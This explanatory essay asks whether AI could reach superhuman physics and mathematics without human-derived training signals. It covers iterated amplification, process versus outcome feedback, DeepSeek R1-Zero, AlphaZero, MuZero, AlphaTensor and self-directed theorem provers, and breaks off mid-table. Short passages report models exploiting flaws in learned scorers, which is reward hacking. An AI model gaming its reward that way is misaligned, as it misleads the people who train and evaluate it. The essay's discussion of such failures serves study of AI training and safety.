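# Can AI reach superhuman reasoning in physics and other sciences without learning from humans?

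## What would it mean to do without human-derived signals?

Most AI systems that do well at mathematics and science learned first from human writing. Their developers trained a model to predict a huge body of text, nearly all of it written by people, and in many cases then paid people to rate or correct its output. A few programs have become highly skilled without such help, most famously at board games. Nobody yet knows whether a program could do the same across physics, mathematics and the other sciences, and surpass the best human scientists. The answer matters for how far AI can go beyond what people already know. It also matters for safety, because a system that never learned from people might know very little about them.

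*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), published in August, is the transcript of a conversation on 28 February 2021 between two AI safety researchers, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Garrabrant thought that an AI with no model of people might be easier to oversee, and wanted to know whether "one could do superhuman STEM work without humans", even without knowing what to do with the answer. Shah replied that the answer was "almost certainly yes" and pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. But Shah later said they would "probably bet against" training an AI to do good STEM reasoning in general without humans, because learning to reason from humans looked so much easier than learning through "an evolution-like process".

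Shah's two answers are compatible because they concern different things. Predicting protein shapes is a single task, and AlphaFold learned it from structures that people had measured in laboratories. So the terms "superhuman", "general" and especially "without humans" are somewhat ambiguous. Information from people enters a model in more ways than one might guess.

### Three ways to train a model

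Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, teaches it only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model starts as a large set of random numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4 as a model trained only in this way. But a model predicting the next line of a physics solution does better if it picks up how physicists proceed, including what they try first, when they approximate, and when they give up on a method. It can learn this from the text without anyone labeling it.

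Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, describes it as learning to maximize a reward set by the person training the model. Actions that lead to reward become more likely, and others become less likely. No person has to judge each attempt, though; in chess, for example, the rules determine who won.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call a training signal "algorithmic" if a program can score the behavior or generate correct examples of it, and "human" if a person has to demonstrate or judge it. They point to tasks that have neither signal, such as advancing the scientific frontier, because no single person can perform them or judge an attempt at them. If they are right, a training signal for superhuman science is especially hard to find.

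Their proposal for such tasks is the scheme now called iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. It is a loop:

$$M_{n+1} = \mathrm{Distill}(\mathrm{Amplify}(H, M_n))$$

Here $H$ is a person and $M_n$ is the model after $n$ rounds. Amplify means that $H$ answers a question with several copies of $M_n$ as assistants. Distill means training a new model to give, in one go, the answers that this slow team arrived at. (*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes the amplified team as Amp(M) and describes the scheme as repeatedly training M to imitate it.)

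Suppose the question is how high above the equator a satellite must orbit to stay over one spot.

1. **At the start**, $M_0$ has random weights and its answers are noise, so $H$ works alone and can manage only small questions. How long does the Earth take to turn once, measured against the stars? 23 hours 56 minutes. How strong is the Earth's gravity at distance $r$ from its center? It is $\mu/r^2$, with $\mu$ about 398,600 km³/s². Distillation trains $M_1$ to give these answers.
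2. **In the next round**, $H$ splits the satellite question up. How long must one orbit take, and how strong is gravity at distance $r$? Copies of $M_1$ can answer both. $H$ adds that a circular orbit with period $T$ needs an acceleration of $4\pi^2 r/T^2$, sets the two accelerations equal, and gets $r = (\mu T^2/4\pi^2)^{1/3}$, about 42,164 km. Then $H$ remembers that $r$ counts from the center of the Earth, subtracts the Earth's radius of 6,378 km, and answers 35,786 km. Distillation trains $M_2$ on the question and that answer.
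3. **In the round after that**, $M_2$ gives the height at once. $H$ can ask something harder, such as how much fuel it takes to put a ton of equipment up there, and treat the height as one subanswer among several.

The person does a smaller share of the work, but always some of it. $H$ chose how to divide the problem, measured the day against the stars (a 24-hour day would put the satellite about 77 km too high), ignored the Moon's pull, caught the mistake about the Earth's radius, and decided when the answer was good enough. Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that the scheme needs a person because there is no external objective, and what counts as a good answer is implicit in how $H$ coordinates the copies.

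Their implementation bears directly on Garrabrant's worry because it includes a model of a human, though a narrow one. To save the expert's time, they train a second model, $H'$, to predict which subquestion the expert, $H$, would ask next and how $H$ would combine the subanswers. $H'$ then replaces $H$ in generating the training data. The main model trains only on questions and finished answers, and may end up solving problems quite differently from $H$.

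Their experiments used a hand-written algorithm instead of people to split up problems in five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. IDA learned these tasks almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, roughly a thousandth of the tens of millions of solved problems that ordinary training needed. They chose tasks with known decompositions, so this ratio can't be carried over to physics, and they acknowledge that the tests don't show whether people can split up real problems. Still, the result makes Garrabrant's next suggestion plausible. He suggested that IDA might be a source of capability as well as a safety measure, a way of moving people's knowledge of "how to break down and solve problems" into the machine. Someone might then be able to use IDA to build a system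 that answers hard physics questions, even if they had no idea how to build one without it. Shah agreed that this was possible.

Shah and Garrabrant differed on how much there is to learn from people. Shah expected learning to speed up with each further bit of good decision-making that designers specify, with IDA as the extreme case where people supply many bits. Garrabrant doubted that human habits of thought add much to what a designer already knows about how decisions *should* go. Shah disagreed, but was not confident.

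### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

Outcome feedback tells the model only that its answer, 35,786 km, is right, while process feedback marks each line of the derivation. This was the distinction that mattered for Garrabrant and Shah, and Shah said afterwards that their conversation had changed his mind about it. Results can be "pretty independent of humans", but judgments about how someone should have reached them may not be.

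In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school problems. They trained one version of a pretrained model on whether its final answers were correct and another to imitate solutions written by people. The first got 23.5% of final answers wrong and the second 22.3%. Raters then checked the reasoning in solutions that reached the right answer. They found at least one bad step in 12.4% of those from the best version trained directly on final answers, and in 3.8% of those from the best process-based method. The raters disagreed a good deal, and the ranges around those two figures overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

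In the same experiments, Uesato and colleagues also trained scoring models, known as reward models, on labels that recorded only whether the final answer was right. The models' scores agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with the labels used in training. They warn that this may be specific to their dataset. If it holds more generally, a likely explanation is that pretraining on human text had already taught the models what a sound step looks like. Removing human feedback would then remove less human influence than it seems to.

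Lightman and colleagues used harder, competition-style mathematics, a stronger model and far more feedback, and found that process feedback clearly outperformed feedback on final answers. On more than 200 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, a scorer trained on step labels picked out a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers. The two training sets were not comparable, but a smaller, better-controlled experiment also favored step labels. The researchers note that a program could check the final answers "without humans", but they saw no simple way to automate checking the steps, so they hired people, who produced 800,000 labels.

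Shah guessed that process feedback would multiply the amount of human information in a physics system by ten, but said the number was made up. For sales or marketing, Shah estimated an increase of about 1%, because those tasks already involve many people.

Label counts can't establish a factor of ten, because they are a poor measure of information. Lightman's team collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or 10.7 per solution, and Uesato's collected 9,856 on 1,560, or 6.3. But Uesato's raters marked only the first serious mistake, if there was one. A ten-step solution therefore has eleven possible verdicts, which carry at most $\log_2 11 \approx 3.5$ bits, compared with at most one bit for a verdict of right or wrong. If a program gives the verdict of right or wrong, a person contributes to that bit only by having written the answer key, so there is almost no human information for a factor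 of ten to multiply.

The content of the feedback matters more than the number of bits. Marking an algebra error conveys something about algebra, and any competent marker would have marked it. But Lightman's labelers had to decide whether each step was "correct and reasonable", and they could give a neutral mark to a step that was valid but a poor idea, which is a matter of human taste. Shah thought the crux was whether there is a "human-independent core" of how to judge a process. If there isn't, Shah argued, process feedback will necessarily carry a lot of information about people, and the system will pick it up. Garrabrant, who was undecided, argued that IDA as intended should work about as well if well-intentioned aliens split up the tasks, which suggests that the skill isn't especially human. But IDA also asks people to oversee the work, and Garrabrant expected that part to bring in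 "the richness of being human" even on a physics problem.

Donald Hobson, who was in the audience, suggested a way to make this more precise. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Every good physics model has a lot of mutual information with every physicist, since both contain Newton's laws. Hobson proposed counting only what remains once physics and other background facts are given, something like $I(W; P \mid E)$, where $W$ is the model's weights, $P$ is facts about people and $E$ is facts about the rest of the world. This would exclude Newton's laws but still count a preference for one style of derivation. Garrabrant thought the right concept probably hasn't been invented yet, and pointed out that mutual information is intractable to compute for real systems. Hobson's proposal is still the best way offered in the conversation to think about which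 signals count as human.

Process feedback has come to depend less on people since then. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites work that constructs step labels automatically, and recent work that trains step-checkers with formal verification tools instead of human annotators. Step-level feedback is useful whatever its source, because a reward given only at the end of a long solution is sparse and does little to locate the error. However, *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a learned step-scorer is imperfect, and a system trained against it can learn to exploit its flaws without reasoning any better. Formal tools also require a domain where "correct step" is defined. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that for an agent acting in a less well-defined setting, the value of a single action has to be estimated from the eventual outcome.

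Without human process feedback, schemes like IDA resemble AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Shah made this comparison about debate, a related proposal in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, saying that without process feedback "it's like AlphaZero". Christiano and colleagues call IDA very similar to AlphaZero's method, with the key difference that AlphaZero's training has an external objective, winning the game. If an automatic checker replaces $H$ and a search procedure does the amplifying, IDA becomes AlphaZero. Neither Garrabrant nor Shah thought IDA's supporters would be excited about that version, but it is the one to study for reaching superhuman physics without people.

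### The routes by which people get in

Human information can reach a model by at least seven routes. The table uses the satellite question as an example for each route and gives two readings of "without human-derived signals".

| Route | What it looks like for the satellite question | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of reasoning | Textbooks and forum posts that derive the orbit | Allowed in pretraining, excluded afterwards | Excluded |
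| Process feedback from people | A physicist marks the line where the algebra fails | Excluded | Excluded |
| Human ratings of results | An expert picks the better of two answers | Excluded | Excluded |
| Choice of problems | Someone thought satellites worth asking about, and set easier questions first | Allowed | Allowed |
| Checkers and simulators | Someone programmed the laws of motion into a simulator | Allowed | Allowed |
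| Measurements | Someone measured the Earth's gravity and the length of its day | Allowed | Allowed |
| Design of the system | Someone chose the network and the learning rule | Allowed | Allowed |

The strict and loose readings differ only over pretraining, which probably supplies most of the human information. Under the strict reading, the system starts from random weights and never sees human prose or a human solution. The loose reading allows pretraining on human text, as long as no person demonstrates, corrects or rates anything afterward.

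If all seven routes were closed, the answer would plainly be no, because even a system that designs its own successors needs somebody to build the first version. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, observes that people "invented and hardwired" the most widely used learning algorithms. Garrabrant wasn't asking for that much, and was not too worried about human information leaking in because the designers had taken some inspiration from people. The last four routes mostly carry facts about the world, or about what people want to know, and much less about how people think. But they still pass on some human thinking, since a carefully graded set of problems is a course of instruction, and a simulator contains laws that physicists took centuries to find.

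Human judgment can also enter training indirectly. To make its R1 model's answers more helpful, the Chinese company DeepSeek had one of its earlier models compare pairs of responses, then trained a scorer on 66,000 such pairs (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). No person rated those pairs, but the judge was a language model whose standard for "helpful" traces back to people, so a strict reader should count its judgments as indirect human ratings.

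The same paper illustrates how much the answer depends on how the question is read. Before R1, DeepSeek built R1-Zero, which was given no human-written reasoning to imitate after pretraining. Fixed rules rewarded the model for a correct final answer, which a program could check, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. Individual reasoning steps were not labeled. DeepSeek also avoided using trained models to score reasoning tasks, because it had seen models exploit such scorers. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It began to check its own work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply.

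R1-Zero's reasoning developed without human-derived signals on the loose reading but not on the strict one, because R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained language model. It could write "wait" in its solutions because it had learned the word from human writing. Its solutions also sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through, which no system could do without having learned both languages from people.

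Ineffable Intelligence, a London company run by David Silver, formerly of DeepMind, is also pursuing the strict reading. According to Kahn, it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, summarize the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." They also describe the agent as learning in "a world built to teach it", so the method could still use a simulator.

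Silver's reasons concern capability. *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) quotes Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as writing that what AI can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science "is rapidly approaching a limit". DeepSeek's researchers similarly argue that a model which copies human reasoning can't surpass its examples. This is a good argument against stopping at imitation but a weaker one for skipping pretraining, since R1-Zero was pretrained on human text and then improved a great deal by other means.

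### Three standards

A claim that some AI has done superhuman science without people needs checking on three counts.

**Superhuman** here means better than the best people in the field working with their usual computers, software, published literature and time. If people had to work without tools, a pocket calculator would count as superhuman at arithmetic. The standard would also be much lower if the comparison were not with the best people. DeepSeek compared R1-Zero with the *average* human entrant in the AIME, and beating the average entrant is a real achievement, but it does not meet this definition.

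**General** means that the skill holds across the problems of a science, including kinds the developers did not prepare the system for. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly reserves the term "superintelligence" for superhuman ability across virtually all domains, which excludes systems that excel in only a few narrow ones. The standard here is lower, because a system could be general in physics even if it were very bad at conversation.

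A system is **independent** if human information cannot reach it through stated routes. Independence comes in degrees, so the useful question about any system is which of the seven routes its builders closed.

Shah's "almost certainly yes" applies to a single task for which people still supply the measurements, and AlphaFold is enough to support it. On the loose reading, R1-Zero goes part of the way toward skill across many problems. The company reports strong results in mathematics, coding, and graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, but a comparison with average entrants does not meet the superhuman standard. On the strict reading, where all three standards apply at once, Shah would bet against success, while Silver has raised a billion dollars to pursue it.

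An audience member asked how anyone would build an AI that doesn't model humans. Garrabrant replied that this was already possible for Go, and that it seemed plausible that "self-play-adjacent" methods could do physics. Shah clarified that this would be in a simulated environment. Garrabrant agreed, but acknowledged that physics seems hard.

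## How did game-playing programs become superhuman with no human examples?

Go was Garrabrant's example of something an AI can already do without modeling people. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs first learned from thousands of human games, and one of them beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program started from random play, trained only against itself, and after three days won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten Lee. Its successor, AlphaZero, used a more general form of the same method for chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go.

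### The training loop

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The network takes a board position and outputs move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$, which estimates the game's outcome from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The network's weights start out random, so at first both outputs are useless. Training then repeats four steps.

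1. The program looks ahead from the current position. It follows 800 lines of play, favoring moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has seldom tried. The network supplies a value for each new position it reaches. If a line reaches the end of the game, the rules supply the true result instead.
2. The program counts how often the search visited each move. These shares, written $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, are a second and usually better set of move probabilities. It picks a move at random in proportion to them, then does the same for the other side.
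3. When the game ends, the rules give the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that, for positions from the game, $\mathbf{p}$ moves toward $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $v$ moves toward $z$. The next games use the new weights.

The fourth step works by reducing a quantity called the loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

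The first term penalizes a bad forecast of the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$. The second term penalizes differences between the network's move probabilities and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of the search's visits that each move received. If the network gave three legal moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the search visited them 560, 160 and 80 times, then $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the term is about 0.99. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.80, if the network's probabilities matched $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The last term, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $c$ is a constant, keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorize particular games.

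The loop makes progress because search picks better moves than the network does alone. A move may look good until the search finds a reply that wins a piece. Training gets the network to rate that move lower without searching, so the next search starts from better guesses. The result $z$ provides an independent check, since without it the network and the search could agree and both be wrong.

### How strong the programs became

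The first AlphaZero paper reported a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, at a fixed one minute per move. The final version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), reported a better test of 1,000 games against Stockfish, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move.

| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
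|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, a champion program | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% of games |

AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish. Chess players study with programs like Stockfish, so AlphaZero is superhuman even compared with people who are allowed to use computers.

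AlphaZero also satisfies the strict reading of "without human-derived signals". People supplied the exact rules, a network laid out to match the board, and a few settings such as the typical number of legal moves, but no examples, corrections or ratings. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of the method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play shogi.

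According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), DeepMind also compared self-play with learning from human games by training a network similar to AlphaGo Zero's on expert games from an online Go server. This network improved very quickly and at first beat the self-play network. After about 20 hours the self-play network overtook it, and ended up some 500 Elo points stronger. (Elo is a rating scale on which a 500-point lead means winning about 95% of games.) Yet at every stage of training, the self-play network was worse at predicting human experts' moves. It is encouraging for Garrabrant's idea that the stronger player was worse at modeling people.

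However, the experiment compared self-play with imitation alone. AlphaGo Master, a later version that started from human games but went beyond them, was much harder to beat. By Discover magazine's account, AlphaGo Zero needed 21 days to pass Master, compared with 36 hours for the version that beat Lee. So human games were unnecessary in Go, but not necessarily harmful. A delay of 20 hours hardly matters when games take so little time. If each trial took a week, the head start from human examples could matter a great deal.

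Self-play sometimes led to the same strategies humans use. AlphaZero found the 12 most popular human chess openings by itself and played each of them often during training. In shogi, it often chose one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other. At least some of what human masters know is evidently about the game itself, so anyone could discover it. Garrabrant hoped the same might be true of good reasoning in general.

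### Taking the rules out of the search

AlphaZero can look ahead only because it can compute exactly what the board will look like after each move. A scientist planning an experiment usually can't do that. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, removed this requirement by replacing the rules inside the search with a learned model (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). The model has three parts. The first turns the current position into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The third produces move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The search runs entirely on hidden states, which don't have to resemble a board as long as they lead to accurate predictions.

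MuZero still relied on a real game program, which applied the rules to each move it actually played and returned the new position and any reward, including who had won. But MuZero had to learn the consequences of those rules from experience.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. In Go, its learned model was as good as a perfect one, even when the search ran for 10 seconds a move instead of the tenth of a second used in training. In Atari, searching more than about 100 lines of play brought no further gain. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the learned model was less accurate there. MuZero also used 20 billion frames of experience per Atari game, which is more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. A version designed to reuse old experience used 200 million frames, or about 39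 days. Its median score was seven times that of human testers, well below the 20 times that the full version reached.

### A mathematical result from a one-player game

AlphaTensor applied the method to a problem that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices (square tables of numbers) the usual way takes 8 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes $7^2 = 49$ multiplications instead of 64.

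*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such shortcuts into a single-player game. The "board" is a three-dimensional grid of numbers, called a tensor, that records which products belong in which entry of the answer. For 2×2 matrices it contains eight 1s, one of which records that $a_1 b_1$ is part of $c_1$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the entries of the two matrices and the answer. In each move, the player chooses one multiplication and the places in the answer that will use it, and the program subtracts the corresponding pattern from the board. When only zeros remain, the list of moves is a correct way to multiply the matrices, with one multiplication per move. The player loses a point for each move. If it runs out of moves before clearing the board, it loses further points based on an estimate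 of how many more moves it would need.

The usual method clears a single 1 with each move, so it takes eight moves. One of Strassen's moves multiplies $(a_1 + a_4)$ by $(b_1 + b_4)$ and uses the product in both $c_1$ and $c_4$. If played first, this move clears two of the eight 1s but puts a −1 in six empty places, so the board goes from eight nonzero entries to twelve. A player that always chose the next board with the fewest nonzero entries would never find Strassen's method, which is why a learned estimate of the final result is so useful here.

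AlphaTensor's game has more than a trillion possible moves per turn in most cases of interest, compared with hundreds in chess or Go, so it needed additional help. It is hard to break a tensor into a few moves but easy to add random moves together and see what tensor they make. Fawzi and colleagues generated many solved examples this way and trained the network on them alongside its own games. AlphaTensor therefore learned partly from demonstrations made by a program. DeepMind (2022) says the system started without any knowledge of existing multiplication algorithms and rediscovered Strassen's.

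AlphaTensor's best-known finding is a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and $1 + 1 = 0$. In that setting, no one had improved on the 49 multiplications of Strassen's method for half a century. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 one from 80 to 76.

Other methods soon went further. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$* (2026) reports that Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer beat AlphaTensor's record for 5×5 matrices, and that later researchers improved the 5×5 record again and then the 6×6 one. They used a "flip graph", in which a program with no neural network starts with a correct method and makes small algebraic changes that keep it correct until one saves a multiplication. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous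 Product* (2026) describes another successor, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which automates the search with language models and so relies on human text again. Having an exact score that takes very little computation seems to have mattered more than self-play, which was only one of several ways to use that score.

### Do the same conditions hold in physics?

Board games have exact rules and an unambiguous score. A program can play a practically unlimited number of games, each taking little compute, against an opponent that improves as fast as it does. Physics research sometimes has some of these advantages.

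MuZero shows that the learner doesn't need to know the rules, but the training environment still has to enforce them. In physics, that environment could be a simulator or the real world. A simulator's equations only approximate reality, so a program trained hard enough against it may find designs that work only in the simulator. Go doesn't have this problem because the simulated game is the real game. Real-world experiments also avoid it, but they are slow.

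That makes running enough trials the hardest condition to meet. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second. A laboratory robot running one experiment a minute continuously would take 84 years to do as many. More efficient methods would help. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes methods that cut the computation needed for self-play in Go by a factor of 50, though some are specific to Go. Even if the same reduction applied to experiments, the robot would need 20 months, and few interesting experiments can be done in a minute. The Large Hadron Collider can produce around a billion proton collisions a second, but these repeat one experiment, and a learner needs to choose what to try next.

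Some scientific tasks have a clear score. If the task is to find a material that superconducts at a higher temperature, a thermometer and an electrical measurement settle whether it succeeded. A theory is harder to score. Copernicus's model, with the Sun at the center, at first predicted the positions of the planets little better than Ptolemy's did. A score based only on predictions would have given Copernicus little credit for an idea that proved very fruitful. Strassen's odd-looking move also paid off later, but that game ends with a final score after a few moves, while the value of Copernicus's idea took more than a century to become clear.

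Physics has no opponent, but an opponent isn't strictly necessary, since AlphaTensor didn't have one either. An opponent helps by producing results the learner can learn from. A learner that wins half its games gets one bit of information from each result, while one that wins one game in a thousand gets about 0.011 bits on average, so a beginner playing Stockfish would learn almost nothing. Self-play automatically keeps the odds near even. AlphaTensor instead used partial credit, ready-made solved examples and a mixture of matrix sizes. A physics system would need a similar supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. A second program could set them, as developers have tried in theorem proving and with language models, but it is easy to make a physics problem harder without making it more worthwhile. Self-play in chess avoids this problem because every game, however strange,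 is practice at chess.

### What could be brute-forced

Hobson, who had suggested the conditional measure of human information, also pointed out from the audience that anything these methods can do in practice is "easy to brute-force" if computing power is unlimited. A program could in principle work through every chess position and find the best move in each. *Learning to Play* puts the number of positions at $10^{47}$, so this would take about $5 \times 10^{31}$ years at Stockfish's speed. AlphaZero took a large shortcut by training on fewer than three billion positions, but the rules of chess had already determined the answers it found.

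If Hobson is right, self-play can help only with the parts of science where unlimited computing would be enough. Those parts are large. In modulo-2 arithmetic, checking whether 22 multiplications are enough for 3×3 matrices means going through some $10^{158}$ combinations. The question is well defined, but *So Many Ways to Multiply $3\times3$ Matrices* (November 2026) still catalogues methods that use 23. Whether a particular crystal superconducts at room temperature also follows, as far as anyone knows, from equations that physicists already have but can't solve for so many electrons. But no amount of computing can determine what dark matter is made of without new observations, because many answers fit everything physicists have measured so far.

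Garrabrant imagined making an AI very good at problems that people could solve by brute force in principle, then using it to do science. Hobson suggested a general solver for differential equations. Garrabrant thought that questions about how to build a quantum computer might be turned into mathematics, but didn't know how to get from there to something like reliable brain scanning. Self-play can't help until someone turns the scientific goal into a problem with a score.

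Not every problem that could be solved by brute force is suitable for learning. A cryptographic hash function turns a message into a short, scrambled-looking string. Trying every possible message would eventually reverse it, but a guess that is wrong by one letter produces a string as different from the target as any other wrong guess, so there are no near misses to learn from. Mathematical proof is a borderline case. Huang (2019) points out in *On Learning to Prove* that chess and Go have finitely many positions, while mathematical statements can be about infinitely many objects. A program that tries every possible proof will eventually find one if it exists, but may run forever if none does.

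## Can mathematics be learned from axioms alone?

Mathematics is closer to a board game than any other science is, because a program can check whether the rules were followed. Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program called a proof checker then tests whether each step follows from the axioms (the starting assumptions) by the permitted rules. It can accept or reject a proof of any length without human judgment. Lean also shows after each step whether the step was legal and what remains to be proved. "Correct step" therefore has an exact meaning in mathematics, which it lacks in most of science.

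However, a chess program always starts from the same position, while a prover needs a statement to prove. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) call mathematics a game with "intrinsic rewards". Its rules determine whether a proof is correct, but not which statements are worth proving.

An earlier program, TacticZero, learned to prove theorems that people had stated, without using their proofs. In *TacticZero*, Wu, Walder and colleagues (2021) gave it 1,074 theorem statements from the library of the proof assistant HOL4 and let it find proofs by trial and error. Each move was a tactic, a small program that carries out a familiar step such as simplification or induction. After this practice, TacticZero proved 132 of 268 new theorems, with 10 seconds for each. Three conventional provers together proved 112, only 61 of which TacticZero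 also proved. But people had also written the tactics, and the network that turned formulas into numbers had learned from HOL4's library. Wu and colleagues also used only theorems they knew these tactics could prove.

### A program that sets its own problems

Poesia and colleagues' program, MINIMO, also works without human-written statements. One language model, starting from random weights, proposes conjectures and guides the search for their proofs. A random model would almost never write a meaningful formula, so at each step the program works out which symbols could continue a well-formed statement, and the model chooses among them. In arithmetic, for example, only a number can follow the function that adds one. The resulting conjectures are always meaningful but may be false.

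Training repeats four steps:

1. The model proposes 200 conjectures.
2. A tree search similar to AlphaZero's tries to prove each one, within a fixed budget.
3. For each proof found, the program computes how probable the current model considers it. The least probable 10% mark their statements as hard and the most probable half mark theirs as trivial. The rest count as easy.
4. The model trains on the proofs and on the labeled statements. In the next round, the program asks it for hard ones.

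The labels depend on the current model, so a hard statement becomes an easy one as the model improves. This keeps the difficulty matched to the model's ability, as an equally strong opponent does in chess.

At first the search proves only 10–20% of the conjectures, which alone would give the model little to learn from. MINIMO therefore also trains the model on failed searches, using a method called hindsight relabeling. Suppose the model conjectures that 2 + 1 = 0. The search can't prove this, but along the way it may prove that 2 + 1 = 3. The program records that statement with its proof and trains the model on it as if it had been the goal. One failed search can yield hundreds of new true statements. When Poesia and colleagues turned relabeling off, the model soon proposed only easy conjectures in all three subjects they tried.

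After five rounds, MINIMO was proving longer theorems of its own in each subject:

| Subject | Average proof, first to last round | Longest proof, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 2.75 to 4.21 steps | 5 to 11 steps |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 to 3.35 steps | 4 to 7 steps |
| Group theory | 2.67 to 5 steps | 4 to 9 steps |

It also got better at theorems that people had chosen, although it never trained on them. The tests were 35 theorems from a 1952 logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to use Lean. Only the final version proved that $(n+1) + m = (n+m) + 1$ for all whole numbers, which requires induction on $m$, not $n$.

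These results are modest, and the group theory conjectures show what went wrong. MINIMO's early ones included $e = e$, where $e$ is the group's identity element, the equivalent of 1 in multiplication. The one with the longest proof in the last round stated that if $e = (g^{-1})^2$, then $e^2 = e(e(e((g^{-1})^2)))$. Both sides of the second equation equal $e$, so it is a longer way of writing $e = e$.

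Poesia and colleagues blame the lack of lemmas, which are proved results that later proofs can cite in a single step. MINIMO starts every proof from the axioms. Proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer, so proofs of deep theorems soon become too long to find, and the easiest way to make a statement harder is to make it more complicated.

### Building a library of lemmas

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, built a program that does accumulate lemmas. It works in propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by words like "if" and "not", and it starts from three axioms:

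- Ax1: $A \to (B \to A)$
- Ax2: $(A \to (B \to C)) \to ((A \to B) \to (A \to C))$
- Ax3: $(\neg A \to \neg B) \to (B \to A)$

The arrow means "implies" and $\neg$ means "not". Each letter can stand for any formula. The only rule, modus ponens (MP), lets us conclude $Y$ from $X$ and $X \to Y$.

The program keeps a stack of formulas and has four possible actions. Three of them put a copy of an axiom on top. The fourth, MP, takes the top formula, which must have the form $X \to Y$, and the one below it, which must match $X$. It removes both and puts $Y$ in their place. To make the two match, the program may substitute formulas for letters, using the most general substitution that works. When only one formula is left on the stack, the actions so far are a proof of it.

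It takes five actions to prove that $A$ implies $A$. Each copy of an axiom gets its own letters:

| Action | Stack afterward, from bottom to top |
|---|---|
| Ax1 | $D \to (E \to D)$ |
| Ax1 | $D \to (E \to D)$; $\;F \to (G \to F)$ |
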